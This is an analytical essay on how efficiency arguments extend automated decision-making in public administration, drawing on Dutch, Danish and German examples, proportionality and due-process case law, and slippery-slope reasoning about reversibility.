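# How Efficiency Arguments Extend Automated Decision-Making in Welfare, Tax and Immigration Administration

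## What governments delegate to automated systems

Automated decision-making in public administration is the use of software for casework that officials used to do, such as deciding who receives a benefit, how much tax a person owes or whether a traveller gets a visa. Governments have introduced such systems since the 1960s, often one task at a time. Delegation means giving a system all or part of an official's task. The usual argument for delegation is an efficiency justification, the claim that it saves money, time or staff, or makes decisions more consistent.

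An ordinary benefit claim shows what governments can delegate. *Advice for decision making* (2013) is the staff guide at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which still uses it and last updated it on 9 November 2026. In an example from one chapter, *ADM A1*, a man called Norman claims Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit.

An official deciding Norman's claim first gathers the facts. She may send him to a consultation with a health professional, such as a nurse or physiotherapist, and she reads the report with the rest of the file. Then she applies the law, including relevant rulings by judges, to those facts. Some of this is dates and arithmetic, but some requires judgement. If Norman misses the consultation, she has to find out whether he had a good reason. If he did, he gets another appointment; otherwise she turns the claim down. No statute defines "good cause",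 the matching phrase for a related sickness benefit, and officials weigh such things as the claimant's health and delays in the post.

She also has some discretion, a legal power to choose between lawful outcomes. For instance, where evidence on certain matters is missing, she can make an assumption and decide at once, or wait. Norman's decision letter also serves as a statement of reasons. If he queries it, an official should offer him an explanation that deals with the points he raises, by telephone if possible. If the decision is wrong, the department can revise it or replace it with a new one, and a tribunal can change it on appeal.

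In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make any decision that an official could make under the benefit laws listed there, so long as someone answerable is responsible for the computer's operation. But according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, the Department for Work and Pensions has stressed that it automates only processing steps that follow rules and leaves the decisions to people. This distinction did not fully reassure JUSTICE, because in many cases the automated steps were causing significant errors in the decisions. An official who receives a wrong figure will usually reach a wrong result, so any description of what governments delegate has to include the automated steps that come before a decision.

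### A ladder of delegation

The ladder below has six rungs. It runs from systems that only fetch information to systems that choose between lawful outcomes.

| Rung | What the system does | What an official still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information support | Stores, fetches and displays facts | Assesses and decides every case |
| 2. Triage | Sorts cases by risk or complexity, which sets how much human attention each receives | Decides, with more or less time per case |
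| 3. Recommendation | Proposes an outcome | Accepts, changes or rejects it |
| 4. Automatic approval | Grants claims that meet its conditions | Decides the remaining claims |
| 5. Automatic refusal or penalty | Refuses, reclaims or fines | Looks at a case if the person objects |
| 6. Automatic decisions involving discretion | Chooses between several lawful outcomes | Looks at a case if the person objects |

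Rungs 4 to 6 produce automated decisions, which have legal effect and are issued without an official examining the individual case. Human review means that an official examines a system's output and can change it. It is built into rung 3, but on rungs 5 and 6 it happens only if someone complains. The rungs are not ordered by technical difficulty, since refusing a claim requires no more sophisticated software than granting one. But a wrongful grant costs the treasury money, while a wrongful refusal can leave a household unable to pay its rent.

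Real systems often combine several levels of automation. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, describe how the Dutch child benefit office is notified of each registered birth, prepares an application from the record and asks the parents to check it. In 2014, software decided 77% of cases. Officials handled the rest, either because the system had flagged a fraud risk or because there was a foreign element and the data were incomplete. The Dutch tax authority worked in much the same way on a larger scale. Software decided about 90% of 11 million annual returns, and fraud-risk rules selected the others for an official. Triage makes the automatic decisions possible in these systems because it removes the cases that the software handles badly.

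Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, found a similar split in Denmark. In three of the four fields they studied (illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation for tax), software issued 70 to 80% of decisions on its own. Two of these three systems were still being introduced, so their percentages are provisional. When a case called for discretion or lacked essential data, the system passed it to an official with suggested next steps, and the case returned to the system afterwards. In the fourth field, which concerned people returning to work after a long illness, officials handled every case and talked with people fairly often to judge whether they could hold a job.

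Almost no system in these accounts reaches rung 6, partly because of the law. Roehl (2023) explains in *Automated Decision-making and Good Administration* that when a statute requires an authority to consider individual circumstances, the authority cannot leave the decision to a system that is unable to depart from its rules. Lawyers call doing so fettering a discretion. The same point applies to British benefits, according to an article in Counsel, a magazine for English barristers. Even with section 2 in force, a lack of human oversight may make an automated decision unlawful.

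### How systems climb and spread

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the awarding of Dutch student grants from officials' discretion to almost full automation. Before the mid-1960s, the officials who awarded the grants knew many of the applicants and had enormous leeway. A girl could receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

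The first computers used in student finance stored data and printed letters. Printing standard letters required standard categories of outcome, and therefore a standard way of assessing cases. This determined in advance which facts to collect. Growing numbers of applicants also encouraged standardization. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. In 1986, a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in detail, and from then on software decided applications without an official's approval. A person looked at a case only when a student lodged an objection.

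A single reform in the Netherlands replaced officials' discretion over speeding fines with automated processing. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case. Then the legislature moved the offence from criminal to administrative law and fixed the penalties. Cameras recorded the number plate, a central agency's computers issued the fine, and no official considered the circumstances until a prosecutor received an appeal. The new law also removed the chance of a lower fine for drivers who could prove that a road sign was missing.

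In both cases, the task moved from rung 6 to rung 5 because lawmakers took most of the discretion out of the law, not because anyone built a machine that could exercise it. A legal bar on automating discretionary decisions therefore protects less than it seems to, because a legislature can get around it by rewriting the law to require less discretion.

Automation also spreads from one subject to another. The Dutch child benefit office sends notice of each decision to the body that pays a means-tested supplement, whose computers then start preparing an application for the supplement. The income figure that the tax software determines goes into a national database, and other agencies rely on it. Errors pass between agencies in the same way. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues examined, a decision stored as a code sometimes could not be deleted after the office had retracted it, and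 the only remedy was to attach a note that it was inaccurate.

Human review can disappear without any formal change. The Dutch officials who pressed the button in the early 1980s were still officially responsible for assessing every application.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that automation moves discretion from the "street-level" officials who meet the public to the people who design the systems. Somebody has to decide what a vague term in a statute means before a programmer can code it, and that decision then applies to every case. For example, the designers of the student grant system chose an interpretation of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. By 2020, Zouridis and colleagues had included data analysts among those who exercise discretion, since analysts look for the patterns that mark a taxpayer as risky. Ministers and senior managers still have to approve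 each new application or link. But in the child benefit and tax systems, not even the IT experts could isolate the decision rules from the rest of the software, so it is hard to see how a minister could supervise those rules.

By contrast, a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, cited by Zouridis and colleagues, found that front-line staff in such offices keep room for interpretation and that computers merely hide it. Bovens and Zouridis also limit their claim to "decision-making factories", offices that process thousands of similar cases under detailed if-then rules. They describe a loop in these offices in which software increases the pressure to centralise, formalise and standardise, and each of these changes makes more software attractive. Their evidence comes from two Dutch cases, so it cannot show how common the loop is.

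### Written rules and learned models

Nearly all the Dutch software was rule-based, meaning it applied conditions that people had written. For example, when a child turns six, the software changes the rate and pays the new amount. A learned model's behaviour comes from training on data instead. The Danish property valuations rely partly on a learned model, and the farm subsidy system uses image recognition.

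The difference between rule-based systems and learned models matters most when officials have to explain a decision or correct an error. With a rule-based system, an official can in principle find the condition that led to a refusal, quote it to the claimant and have it changed, although the untraceable Dutch rules show that this can fail in practice. A learned model may contain no such condition. The type of software does not determine how much of the decision is automated, however. Danish property valuation used a learned model and decided a high share of cases automatically, while the return-to-work system ran on written rules and never decided a case alone.

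Rule-based software needs facts in fixed fields, but much of what matters in a claim like Norman's arrives as prose. Language models, which are learned models trained on very large amounts of text, remove this barrier. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes how, by late 2026, claimants can use language models to put complex rules into plain words and draft legally coherent complaints. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as web search, can check a person's data against entitlement rules and watch for benefits the person has never claimed. An office could use the same abilities on its own files to read a doctor's letter, test it against the rules and draft a decision with reasons, which makes rung 6 technically feasible.

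Claimants' use of AI tools also gives governments a new reason to automate. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of AI-driven surges in submissions to government. Some German social courts attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. The attribution is often uncertain, and only some of the surges the researchers charted began around ChatGPT's release in 2022. Still, an office that receives many more claims without gaining staff can now argue for automation on efficiency grounds.

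### Efficiency and the proportionality test

"Efficiency" covers at least four benefits that go to different people, and a government that defends a system as "efficient" may have only one of them in mind. Lower cost helps the office and the taxpayer. Speed also helps the claimant, at least when the claim is approved. Consistency means that similar cases get similar decisions, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. It also means that one mistake in the code affects every similar case. Reaching people who never apply differs from the other benefits because it usually raises spending. For example, a benefit office that finds parents through the birth register will pay some who would never have applied.

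Courts and legislatures in many countries test such measures for proportionality. Suppose an office wants software to refuse a disability claim automatically whenever the claimant misses the medical consultation. The test has four steps:

1. **Legitimate aim.** The office wants to clear a backlog of undecided claims.
2. **Suitability.** Automatic refusals do shorten the queue.
3. **Necessity.** The measure fails if a less restrictive alternative, one that achieves the aim as well while burdening people less, is available; a text-message reminder might be enough.
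4. **Fair balance.** The weeks saved have to justify the harm to a claimant who missed the appointment because he was in hospital.

Efficiency can enter this test both as an aim and as a weight in the final balance. This raises the question of whether accepting efficiency as a benefit creates a ratchet, in which steps towards automation are easier to justify or carry out than steps back. A second question is whether such a ratchet would take control away from people, since an office can automate nine-tenths of its decisions and still answer to ministers, courts and voters. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and states through many small replacements of human work and judgement by AI, without any sudden takeover. They argue that states have served human interests partly because they needed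 human labour and thought to function, and that each replacement slightly weakens that need.

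## How efficiency counts in proportionality tests, and when a ratchet follows

Efficiency can affect the result at every step of a proportionality test. At the first step, a government can name efficiency as part of its aim. Menéndez González and Syrrakos (2024), in *Preserving Public Values in The Automated State*, argue that giving priority to monetary efficiency greatly widens what counts as a legitimate goal, until saving money looks like a public value in its own right.

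Suitability is then easy to show, since nearly any working software saves some official's time. Warthon (2024), in *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest*, gives an example from EU law, a fee that patients had to pay to see their own medical files. An Advocate General, whose advice does not bind the EU's highest court, considered the fee suitable because it might deter unnecessary requests and spare doctors avoidable paperwork.

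Warthon also reports a long dispute about whether anyone can do the weighing the final step requires. Critics such as the legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis object that rights and public interests have no common measure, and that weighing them against each other already demotes the rights. Defenders reply that the weighing starts with a presumption in favour of the right. Even with that presumption, a ministry has a practical advantage, because it can state its savings in pounds while a claimant has to describe what a wrong refusal did to her life.

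Efficiency's influence is least visible at the necessity step, where a court looks for a less restrictive alternative. A German case about a database shows how efficiency affects that search.

### The register of foreigners

Heinz Huber, an Austrian insurance agent, moved to Germany in 1996. The authorities entered him in a central register of foreign nationals, which recorded his passports, residence status, earlier addresses and journeys into and out of the country. Germans appeared only in the population registers that each district kept for all its inhabitants. In 2000 Huber asked the authorities to delete his entry, and when they refused, he sued.

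An administrative court in Cologne ruled for him, holding that the aim of handling residence cases quickly could not justify a general register of this kind. The government appealed, and the higher court asked the EU's judges about a data protection rule that allowed an authority to process personal data if this was "necessary" for a task in the public interest. It wanted to know whether making administration simpler could be enough.

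In *Heinz Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2008), the European Court of Justice accepted that a state needs information to check who has a right to live there. Germany already had some 7,700 district registers, so the court had to consider whether a central one was also necessary. It held that, even if the district registers contained everything the immigration authorities required, a central register could be necessary if it allowed them to apply residence law more effectively. The court did not say how much more effectively, and it left the German courts to check whether the register met this condition.

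The judges did set limits. The register could hold only the data needed to apply residence law, the authority had to keep it up to date, and only bodies with powers in that field could have access for that purpose. The judges also rejected its use for statistics and for fighting crime. Anonymous figures were enough for statistics, so storing data on named individuals could not be necessary. Using the register to fight crime was discriminatory because it covered citizens of other EU states but no Germans, while the police pursue offenders of every nationality.

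The necessity requirement counted against the statistical use because anonymous data, the less intrusive alternative, worked just as well. It helped Huber much less on residence law, where the less intrusive alternative was slower or clumsier. His case involved only the lowest rung of the ladder of delegation, with no automated decision, and necessity in data protection law is one part of a full proportionality test, but the same reasoning applies to the higher rungs.

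### When the aim includes speed

Whether an alternative achieves the aim equally well depends on how the government describes the aim.

Suppose the office that wants automatic refusals after a missed medical consultation aims to decide claims correctly. An official who telephones the claimant before refusing does this at least as well as the software, so the automatic refusal fails the test. Now suppose the office aims to decide claims correctly within two weeks and with its present staff. The telephone calls take too long, so they no longer count as an equally effective alternative. If people are slower than software, the same is true of any other procedure in which a person looks at the case. The claimant's argument then depends entirely on the final weighing.

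Courts can't simply ignore cost when they look for alternatives, because an office with an unlimited budget could always hire more officials, and hardly any measure would pass. A court has to decide how much extra time or money an alternative may take and still count as good enough, and the judges in Huber's case gave no figure. One workable approach is to define the aim by the purpose of the statute, such as paying disabled people what the law grants them, and to leave the savings for the final step, where the court at least has to weigh them openly against the harm.

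### Counting cost as a factor of its own

American courts weigh cost openly from the start when they judge benefit procedures under the constitutional guarantee of due process. They use a balancing test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled, and his payments stopped, with a hearing available only afterwards. Eldridge argued that the hearing had to come first, as the Court had held for welfare recipients in 1970.

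The justices weighed three factors:

1. the person's interest in what the government is about to take away;
2. the risk that the existing procedure takes it away wrongly, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguard would require.

Six of the eight justices who took part sided with the government. The majority thought that losing disability benefits would usually hurt less than losing welfare, because disability benefits did not depend on financial need. They also thought a hearing would add little, because doctors' written reports settled most cases. The parties' estimates of the cost varied widely, and the majority said only that it would "not be insubstantial". They added that cost alone could not decide the matter, but warned that money spent protecting people who were probably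 not entitled to benefits might come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

The majority shaped the procedure around typical cases and accepted that it would fit rare ones badly. By one count, 58.6% of appeals against reconsidered decisions succeeded. The government preferred to divide successful appeals by all refusals, which gave 3.3%. This method counts every wrong refusal that nobody appeals as correct, a serious weakness when software issues refusals in bulk and many people never object. The two dissenting justices looked at what had happened to Eldridge. His lender had foreclosed on the family's home, and their furniture had been repossessed, so he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

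Courts applying the test also compare a proposed step with the existing procedure, so a claimant has to show that an additional safeguard is worth its cost. An interview is part of the existing procedure until the office replaces interviews with software. After that, it counts as an additional safeguard, and a claimant who wants one has to argue for new spending.

### Courts that refused convenience as a reason

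Three years before Eldridge's case, the same court was much less receptive to arguments about savings. Sharron Frontiero, an Air Force lieutenant, applied for housing and medical benefits for her husband. A serviceman received these benefits for his wife whether or not she depended on him, but a servicewoman had to prove that her husband relied on her for more than half of his support, which Frontiero could not do. The government conceded that the difference served only administrative convenience. About 99% of service members were men, and it was easier to presume that their wives were dependants than to check.

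In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule by eight votes to one. Four of the justices, quoting an earlier case, wrote that "the Constitution recognizes higher values than speed and efficiency". They also doubted that the rule was efficient, because the government had no concrete evidence of savings. Many wives would have failed the dependency test, so paying for all of them may have cost more than checking each one. Officials already checked husbands cheaply, using sworn statements.

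The Supreme Court of Canada's *Singh v. Minister of Employment and Immigration* (1985) concerned seven people whose claims to refugee status the minister had rejected. They could apply to an appeal board, but the law required the board to reject them without a hearing unless it thought they would probably succeed. They also did not know the minister's full case against them. The government argued that the board already had a heavy caseload and that a hearing for every applicant would be an unreasonable burden.

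All six judges ruled for the claimants, three under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms and three under the older Bill of Rights. Justice Wilson, writing for the three who relied on the Charter, said its guarantees would be illusory if a government could ignore them whenever it was convenient to do so. She left open whether a prohibitive cost might justify a limit on these rights, but found that the minister had not shown such a cost.

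These two rulings protect an ordinary benefit claimant less than their language suggests. Frontiero had suffered sex discrimination, and the refugee claimants faced a possible return to persecution. A dispute over a stopped payment looks more like Eldridge's case, where the court took cost into account. Both governments also brought weak evidence, and a ministry with audited figures might do better. The rulings still establish that convenience is not a sufficient reason when an important right is at stake, and that a court can demand proof of the savings.

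### Efficiency as a reason to explain less

The burden on officials can also be a reason to tell people less about an automated decision. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people who receive a fully automated decision a right to meaningful information about its logic. Warthon examines the grounds on which governments may restrict this right. One is the fear that people will game the system, which the Dutch government cited when it kept the workings of its fraud-detection system SyRI secret. Another is administrative burden. An office may refuse or charge for a request that is clearly unfounded or excessive.

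The EU's Court of Justice has given this argument some weight. A man in Rotterdam asked the city who had received his personal data over the previous two years, and the city answered for only one year because it had erased the older records. The court found that the city had not struck a fair balance, but accepted that keeping such records for a long time could be an excessive burden if there were many recipients.

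The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, maintains that a burden on public budgets is not enough to justify restricting people's rights. An office that pleads excessive effort has to prove it. Warthon also cites the legal scholar René Mahieu, who argues that an office cannot rely on the complexity of its processing alone. This limit is particularly important for learned models, because explaining one takes more work than quoting a written rule. If difficulty were a good excuse, an office would owe people less explanation the more opaque its system was.

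### Delay and inconsistency harm claimants too

Claimants can have stronger reasons than the treasury to want fast decisions. In Eldridge's time, a person who lost disability benefits waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing. After the Singh ruling, Canada created a new refugee board and hired hundreds of officers, but claims that had taken months began to take years. Someone with a good claim spends those years not knowing whether she can stay. Human decisions can also be arbitrary, as when the Dutch student received a smaller grant because she could sew.

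A fair test therefore compares the software with the human procedure as it really operates, including delays and prejudice. Some of the benefits of automation then count as benefits to the claimant, so a court is wrong to treat all efficiency as a convenience for the office.

The strength of this reply depends on the kind of decision. A fast refusal does a claimant little good unless it gets her to a competent official sooner. Governments also cause part of the delay, because they decide how many officials to employ. If a ministry can cut its staff, let the queue grow and then cite the queue as a reason for automation, the argument from delay can justify almost any system. A court could guard against this by asking how long people would wait if the office had a reasonable number of staff.

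### Why justified steps need not form a ratchet

Suppose that every step towards automation passes an honest test, so that its benefit exceeds its harm. If no step changes the benefits or harms of another, the total benefit of the series also exceeds its total harm. For example, ten steps that each bring a benefit of 3 and a harm of 2 bring a total benefit of 30 and a total harm of 20. If one step later proves harmful, the office can undo it and keep the rest. The series may still be unjust, since the same people may bear the harm each time, but that does not make the steps hard to reverse.

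Anyone who believes that justified steps lead to an unjustified result has to explain how. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh gives a useful account of how this might happen. He defines a slippery slope as a situation in which decision A, which you may find appealing, makes it materially more likely that others will later take decision B, which you oppose. He thinks such slopes are unlikely among fully rational voters and legislators who have unlimited time and whose preferences fall neatly along a scale, but real voters and legislators do not fit this description. His examples are mostly hypothetical, and he did not look closely at administrative decisions, so his mechanisms are possibilities to check for in each case.

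The four conditions that matter most for a ratchet in government automation are a shifting baseline, harms that appear only past a threshold, harms that no single litigant can raise, and difficulty of reversal.

In *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …*, Volokh describes how adopting a moderate measure changes the range of options people consider. A total ban on handguns looks extreme when a country has no ban, but less extreme once it has banned small, cheap handguns.

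A shifting baseline can also distort the figures. For example, an office where officials decide claims in 8 weeks might install triage software and cut staff, after which the cases that still need an official take 20 weeks. It then proposes automatic refusals, which take 1 week. The proposal saves 19 weeks compared with the current process but only 7 compared with the original, because the other 12 weeks only reverse the delay that the first step caused. The total across both steps is still correct if that delay was counted as a harm when the office adopted triage. Otherwise, removing the delay is counted as a benefit even though causing it was never counted as a harm.

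**Harms past a threshold.** Volokh notes that people may reasonably ignore a change because it is small, although many such changes together amount to something large. Suppose an office has ten officials who can decide cases by hand, and needs four of them to notice faulty output and take over if the software fails. It can lose six, one at a time, without harm, but losing a seventh leaves it with too few. A court or ministry that knew the threshold would stop at six, so this condition leads to bad results only when nobody knows the threshold. That is probably common, because an office may learn how many officials it needed only when the software fails.

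**Harms spread across many people.** If a system wrongly costs 100,000 people £15 each, the total harm is £1.5m, but hardly anyone will go to court over £15. Other harms, such as a general loss of privacy, do not belong to any one person. Menéndez González and Syrrakos argue that proportionality deals badly with such harms because it focuses on the individual. They cite *Bridges*, a British case about live facial recognition by the police. Critics faulted the Court of Appeal's decision in that case for disregarding collective harm.

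The result of a proportionality test depends heavily on when someone carries it out. *Discretion, automation, and proportionality* (Enqvist and Naarttijärvi, 2023) distinguishes four stages of analysis: legislation, the system, the individual decision and later review. A loss of £15 is easy to overlook in an individual decision, but a legislature or a system's designers can see all 100,000 losses together. The EU's AI Act partly uses this advantage by requiring public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they deploy it (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025, *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*).

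Enqvist and Naarttijärvi also conclude that proportionality should be a reason to keep human oversight. Overseers would have to understand the context of a case and check that the outcome is proportionate, which demands much more than the limited oversight in current legal discussions of a "human in the loop". On this view, the proportionality test can slow automation as well as speed it up, depending on who applies it and when.

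**Costly reversal.** Volokh illustrates this condition with a vote on street cameras. The moderate plan is to install cameras but wipe the tapes quickly. The ambitious plan is to keep the tapes permanently and add face recognition. In his example, 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want only the moderate plan and 60% want the ambitious one, but 30% of each of the last two groups find cameras too expensive.

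| Proposal | Who votes for it | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the ambitious plan | 70% of those who want it | 42% |
| Adopt the moderate plan | 70% of both groups that want cameras | 56% |
| Move from the moderate to the ambitious plan, at no extra cost | Everyone who wants the ambitious plan | 60% |

If a change needs 55% of the votes, the ambitious plan fails when someone proposes it directly but passes in two steps, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. A later proposal to remove the cameras also fails, because the people who objected only to the price have nothing to gain once the government has spent the money. The moderates end up with the result they most disliked, which their own votes helped to bring about.

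The same could happen in a benefit office. Digital files and links to tax records may be worth buying just to show officials the facts, and once the office has them, automatic refusal costs little extra. A compromise can also become untenable if it is burdensome to run, as Volokh observes in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*. A rule that an official must examine every unusual case is one such compromise, because someone has to identify those cases and an official has to be available to decide them.

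Volokh suggests that constitutional rights can make moderate plans easier to support, because voters who trust the courts to block a more ambitious plan need not fear that the moderate one will lead to it. Similarly, a firm constitutional bar on automatic refusals could make automatic approvals easier to accept.

### A worked example

An invented example shows the effect of costly reversal. Suppose an automated system saves an office £1.0m a year, and going back to human decisions would lose that saving and add £2.0m a year in rehiring and training. Assume also that a court or ministry can put a yearly figure in pounds on the harm the system does, and that it approves whichever option costs less overall.

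Suppose the harm is £1.5m a year. If the system is still a proposal, it would do £0.5m more harm than good, so it fails the test. If the office already uses it, removing it would cost £3.0m a year and prevent only £1.5m of harm, so the office keeps it. The same happens with any harm between £1.0m and £3.0m.

| Yearly harm | If the system is new | If it is already installed |
|---|---|---|
| Below £1.0m | Approve | Keep |
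| Between £1.0m and £3.0m | Refuse | Keep |
| Above £3.0m | Refuse | Remove |

The middle row is the ratchet, which exists only because going back costs extra. The row covers a range equal to that extra cost, here £2.0m, however much the system saves.

The range of harm covered by the row depends in practice on whether the cost of going back recurs. If rehiring and training cost £2.0m once, and the office looks ten years ahead, the cost comes to £0.2m a year. The office would then keep a system only if its harm stayed below £1.2m, so it would drop the system that does £1.5m of harm. A ministry that plans one year at a time would still count the full £2.0m and keep that system. A court could also refuse to count the cost of going back because the government caused it by dismissing its officials. It would then apply the £1.0m limit to old and new systems alike.

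On the original figures, the office calculates correctly when it keeps the harmful system, because removing it would cost more than the harm it would prevent. Its earlier mistake was to install the system before it knew the harm and to give up its means of going back.

Suppose that, before the system is adopted, there is a 70% chance that its harm will be £0.2m a year and a 30% chance that it will be £2.5m. The expected harm is £0.89m, which is less than the saving, so the system passes by £0.11m a year. But if the harm turns out to be £2.5m, the middle row applies and the office will keep a system that loses £1.5m a year. Being able to drop it freely would be worth 30% of that loss, or £0.45m a year. The office could keep that option by running the system for a trial year while retaining its old staff. The trial would cost £1.0m in delayed savings and would pay for itself, on average, in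 a little over two further years. A claimant could then propose the trial at the necessity step as a less restrictive alternative.

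## Germany and Austria: from automatic tax assessments to AI decisions across government

German tax offices issue about 38 million assessments a year, and by 2006 they had too few people to check them properly. Several offices cleared their backlogs by declaring "green weeks" or "wave-through days", when staff accepted certain groups of returns unchecked. The *Bericht nach § 99 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung über den Vollzug der Steuergesetze* (2012) by the Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office, found that the number of returns fell by 1.4% between 2006 and 2009, but the number of staff who assessed them fell by 1.9%, to the equivalent of 42,737 full-time workers.

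Germany's states run the tax offices, and by 2012 all of them used software that sorted employees' returns by risk. They had so few staff that they saw this as the only way to keep meeting their legal duties.

### How risk filters choose cases

The filter worked mainly with amounts of money, comparing each deduction with a fixed limit or with the taxpayer's figure from the year before. If it flagged nothing, the computer set the tax. Otherwise, an official had to check only the flagged items. The filter also picked out some first-time claims, some items that were due for a periodic check, and 2% of returns at random.

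The auditors went through employees' work expenses for 2009 in seven tax offices.

| Expense claimed | Claims the filter did not flag | Unflagged claims that were implausible | Flagged claims that officials handled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to work | 76% | 52% | 60% |
| Work equipment and other costs | 85% | 60% | 68% |
| Second home near work | 21% | 100% | 39% |
| Meals while away for work | 43% | 34% | 36% |

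The filter could compare numbers but could not read the boxes in which people described their expenses, so it accepted car and health insurance as work expenses. Some mistakes hurt the taxpayer, as when one person sent in receipts for a second home without entering the cost on the form and the filter missed the mismatch. Overall, the offices deducted too little for second homes.

The officials also performed badly, though their error rates are not directly comparable with the filter's because the filter sent them the larger claims. Human involvement clearly did not guarantee a proper check. One state instructed its staff to consider the current workload and avoid backlogs. One office let its staff skip flagged items under certain conditions in the first half of 2010, until the authority above it found out and stopped the practice. Even in the random sample, 79% of returns contained unclear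 points that nobody had followed up.

Mistakes could also last longer than before, because the filter treated an accepted figure as checked and compared the next year's claim with it.

The auditors concluded that the offices were breaking section 88 of the Fiscal Code, Germany's general tax procedure law. The section requires an office to investigate the facts itself, at least far enough to notice unclear, contradictory or incomplete claims. The auditors thought a filter could work if parliament greatly simplified the rules on deductions. Until then, they wanted officials to look over the claims the software could not test.

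### The 2016 reform

Parliament instead changed section 88. A second audit report, the Bundesrechnungshof's *Bericht an den Finanzausschuss des Deutschen Bundestages* (2015), lists the finance ministry's reasons, including an ageing population, scarce staff and better technology. The ministry wanted officials to handle only the risky returns and computers to assess the rest.

Until then, the principles of legality, equal treatment and proportionality had governed how far an office had to investigate. The reform also allowed offices to consider their general experience and "economy and expediency", which the statute now listed alongside proportionality. Under the proportionality principle, an office could already drop an inquiry that would burden someone far more than the matter justified. Now it could also drop an inquiry because the official's time would cost more than the tax it was likely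 to bring in, without having to justify that decision under a proportionality test.

A new section 155(4) let offices issue, correct and cancel tax assessments by computer alone, provided there was no reason for an official to handle the case. Brandt (2016) explains in *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung durch den Finanzausschuss des Deutschen Bundestages* why this raised a legal problem. German law treats an administrative decision as an expression of an official's will, so it must be possible to tell when that will was formed. For vehicle tax, which computers were already assessing on their own, the Federal Fiscal Court had held that the office formed its will when it set up the program. For the new assessments, the government's draft instead chose the moment when the computer finishes processing the case.

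The reform also gave the filters a statutory basis and set conditions on their use. Offices must select enough cases at random, and officials must be able to pull out any case for a full check. Taxpayers who want an official to look at their return can write in a field provided for this purpose. But offices keep the details of the filters secret if publishing them could endanger equal and lawful taxation. To raise the share of automatic assessments, the reform had taxpayers keep their receipts and send them in only if the office asks. Most of the rules took effect at the start of 2017.

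The federal auditors supported the project in principle but warned that it would let offices replace the investigation of individual cases with rules for whole groups. They asked the ministry to define "economy" and to set how often it would review the filters, but the draft that went to the cabinet did neither.

### The judges' and the union's objections

Jürgen Brandt, a Federal Fiscal Court judge speaking for the tax judges' association, the Deutscher Finanzgerichtstag, told parliament's finance committee that tax offices did not need the new criteria in order to automate. Since the 1950s, the court had allowed them to accept a return as long as nothing in it raised doubts, and a computer could process such returns under the old law. The new wording also allowed an office to skip a check when doubts were obvious and the check was possible, proportionate and reasonable. If Brandt was right,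 automation was used to justify a change it did not require.

Brandt also feared that staffing would determine what counted as a risk. An office with too few people to check the flagged returns could make the filter coarser. The federal auditors had already seen tax administrations adjust their filters more to the available staff than to the risk in the returns. Taxpayers could hardly challenge such a change, since they would not know about it. The filters also rated taxpayers' trustworthiness, partly by whether they used a tax adviser, and Brandt thought parliament should at least set the outlines of such criteria. Brandt also expected skipped checks to lead to objections and lawsuits, which would require an official or a judge to investigate after all.

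In its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens* (2016), the public service union ver.di criticised the bill for presenting its measures as having no alternative when the government had never considered the obvious one, hiring more staff. By their own calculations, the tax administrations were short about 11,000 posts, as many as 40 large tax offices have. The bill referred to "given conditions", although the state governments had caused the shortage themselves.

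The union represents the staff and has an interest in more posts, and it gave no figures for its claim that new auditors and investigators would bring in far more tax than they cost. But its point about alternatives does not depend on that claim. The federal government wrote the bill on the assumption that staffing was fixed, and so ruled out hiring before anyone had compared it with a filter. It did have an excuse for this assumption, since the states employed the officials and had cut their numbers.

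The union also showed how small losses go unchecked under an economy test. If an office ignores anything worth less than €2,500 in tax, it will accept a wrong claim worth €1,000. But if the claim is repeated each year, the total loss reaches €3,000 in the third year, which is above the limit.

Parliament kept economy and expediency in the law.

### Equal treatment as a reason to automate

The reform's defenders could reply that automation makes taxation more equal. The ministry said it aimed to enforce tax law lawfully and evenly as well as efficiently. A filter treats two identical claims alike, while an official's check may depend on how busy the office is that week. The error rates from 2009 support this argument, because the officials in that study did not treat cases evenly.

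Until 2010 the filters covered employees but not business income, because software could not yet analyse accounts. When the states extended the filters in 2010 and 2011, they had officials place taxpayers in one of three risk classes, which influenced how closely the office checked the next return. *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021), a report by the state audit office Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, studied these ratings in four tax offices and took the efficiency argument further by recommending an end to them in the medium term.

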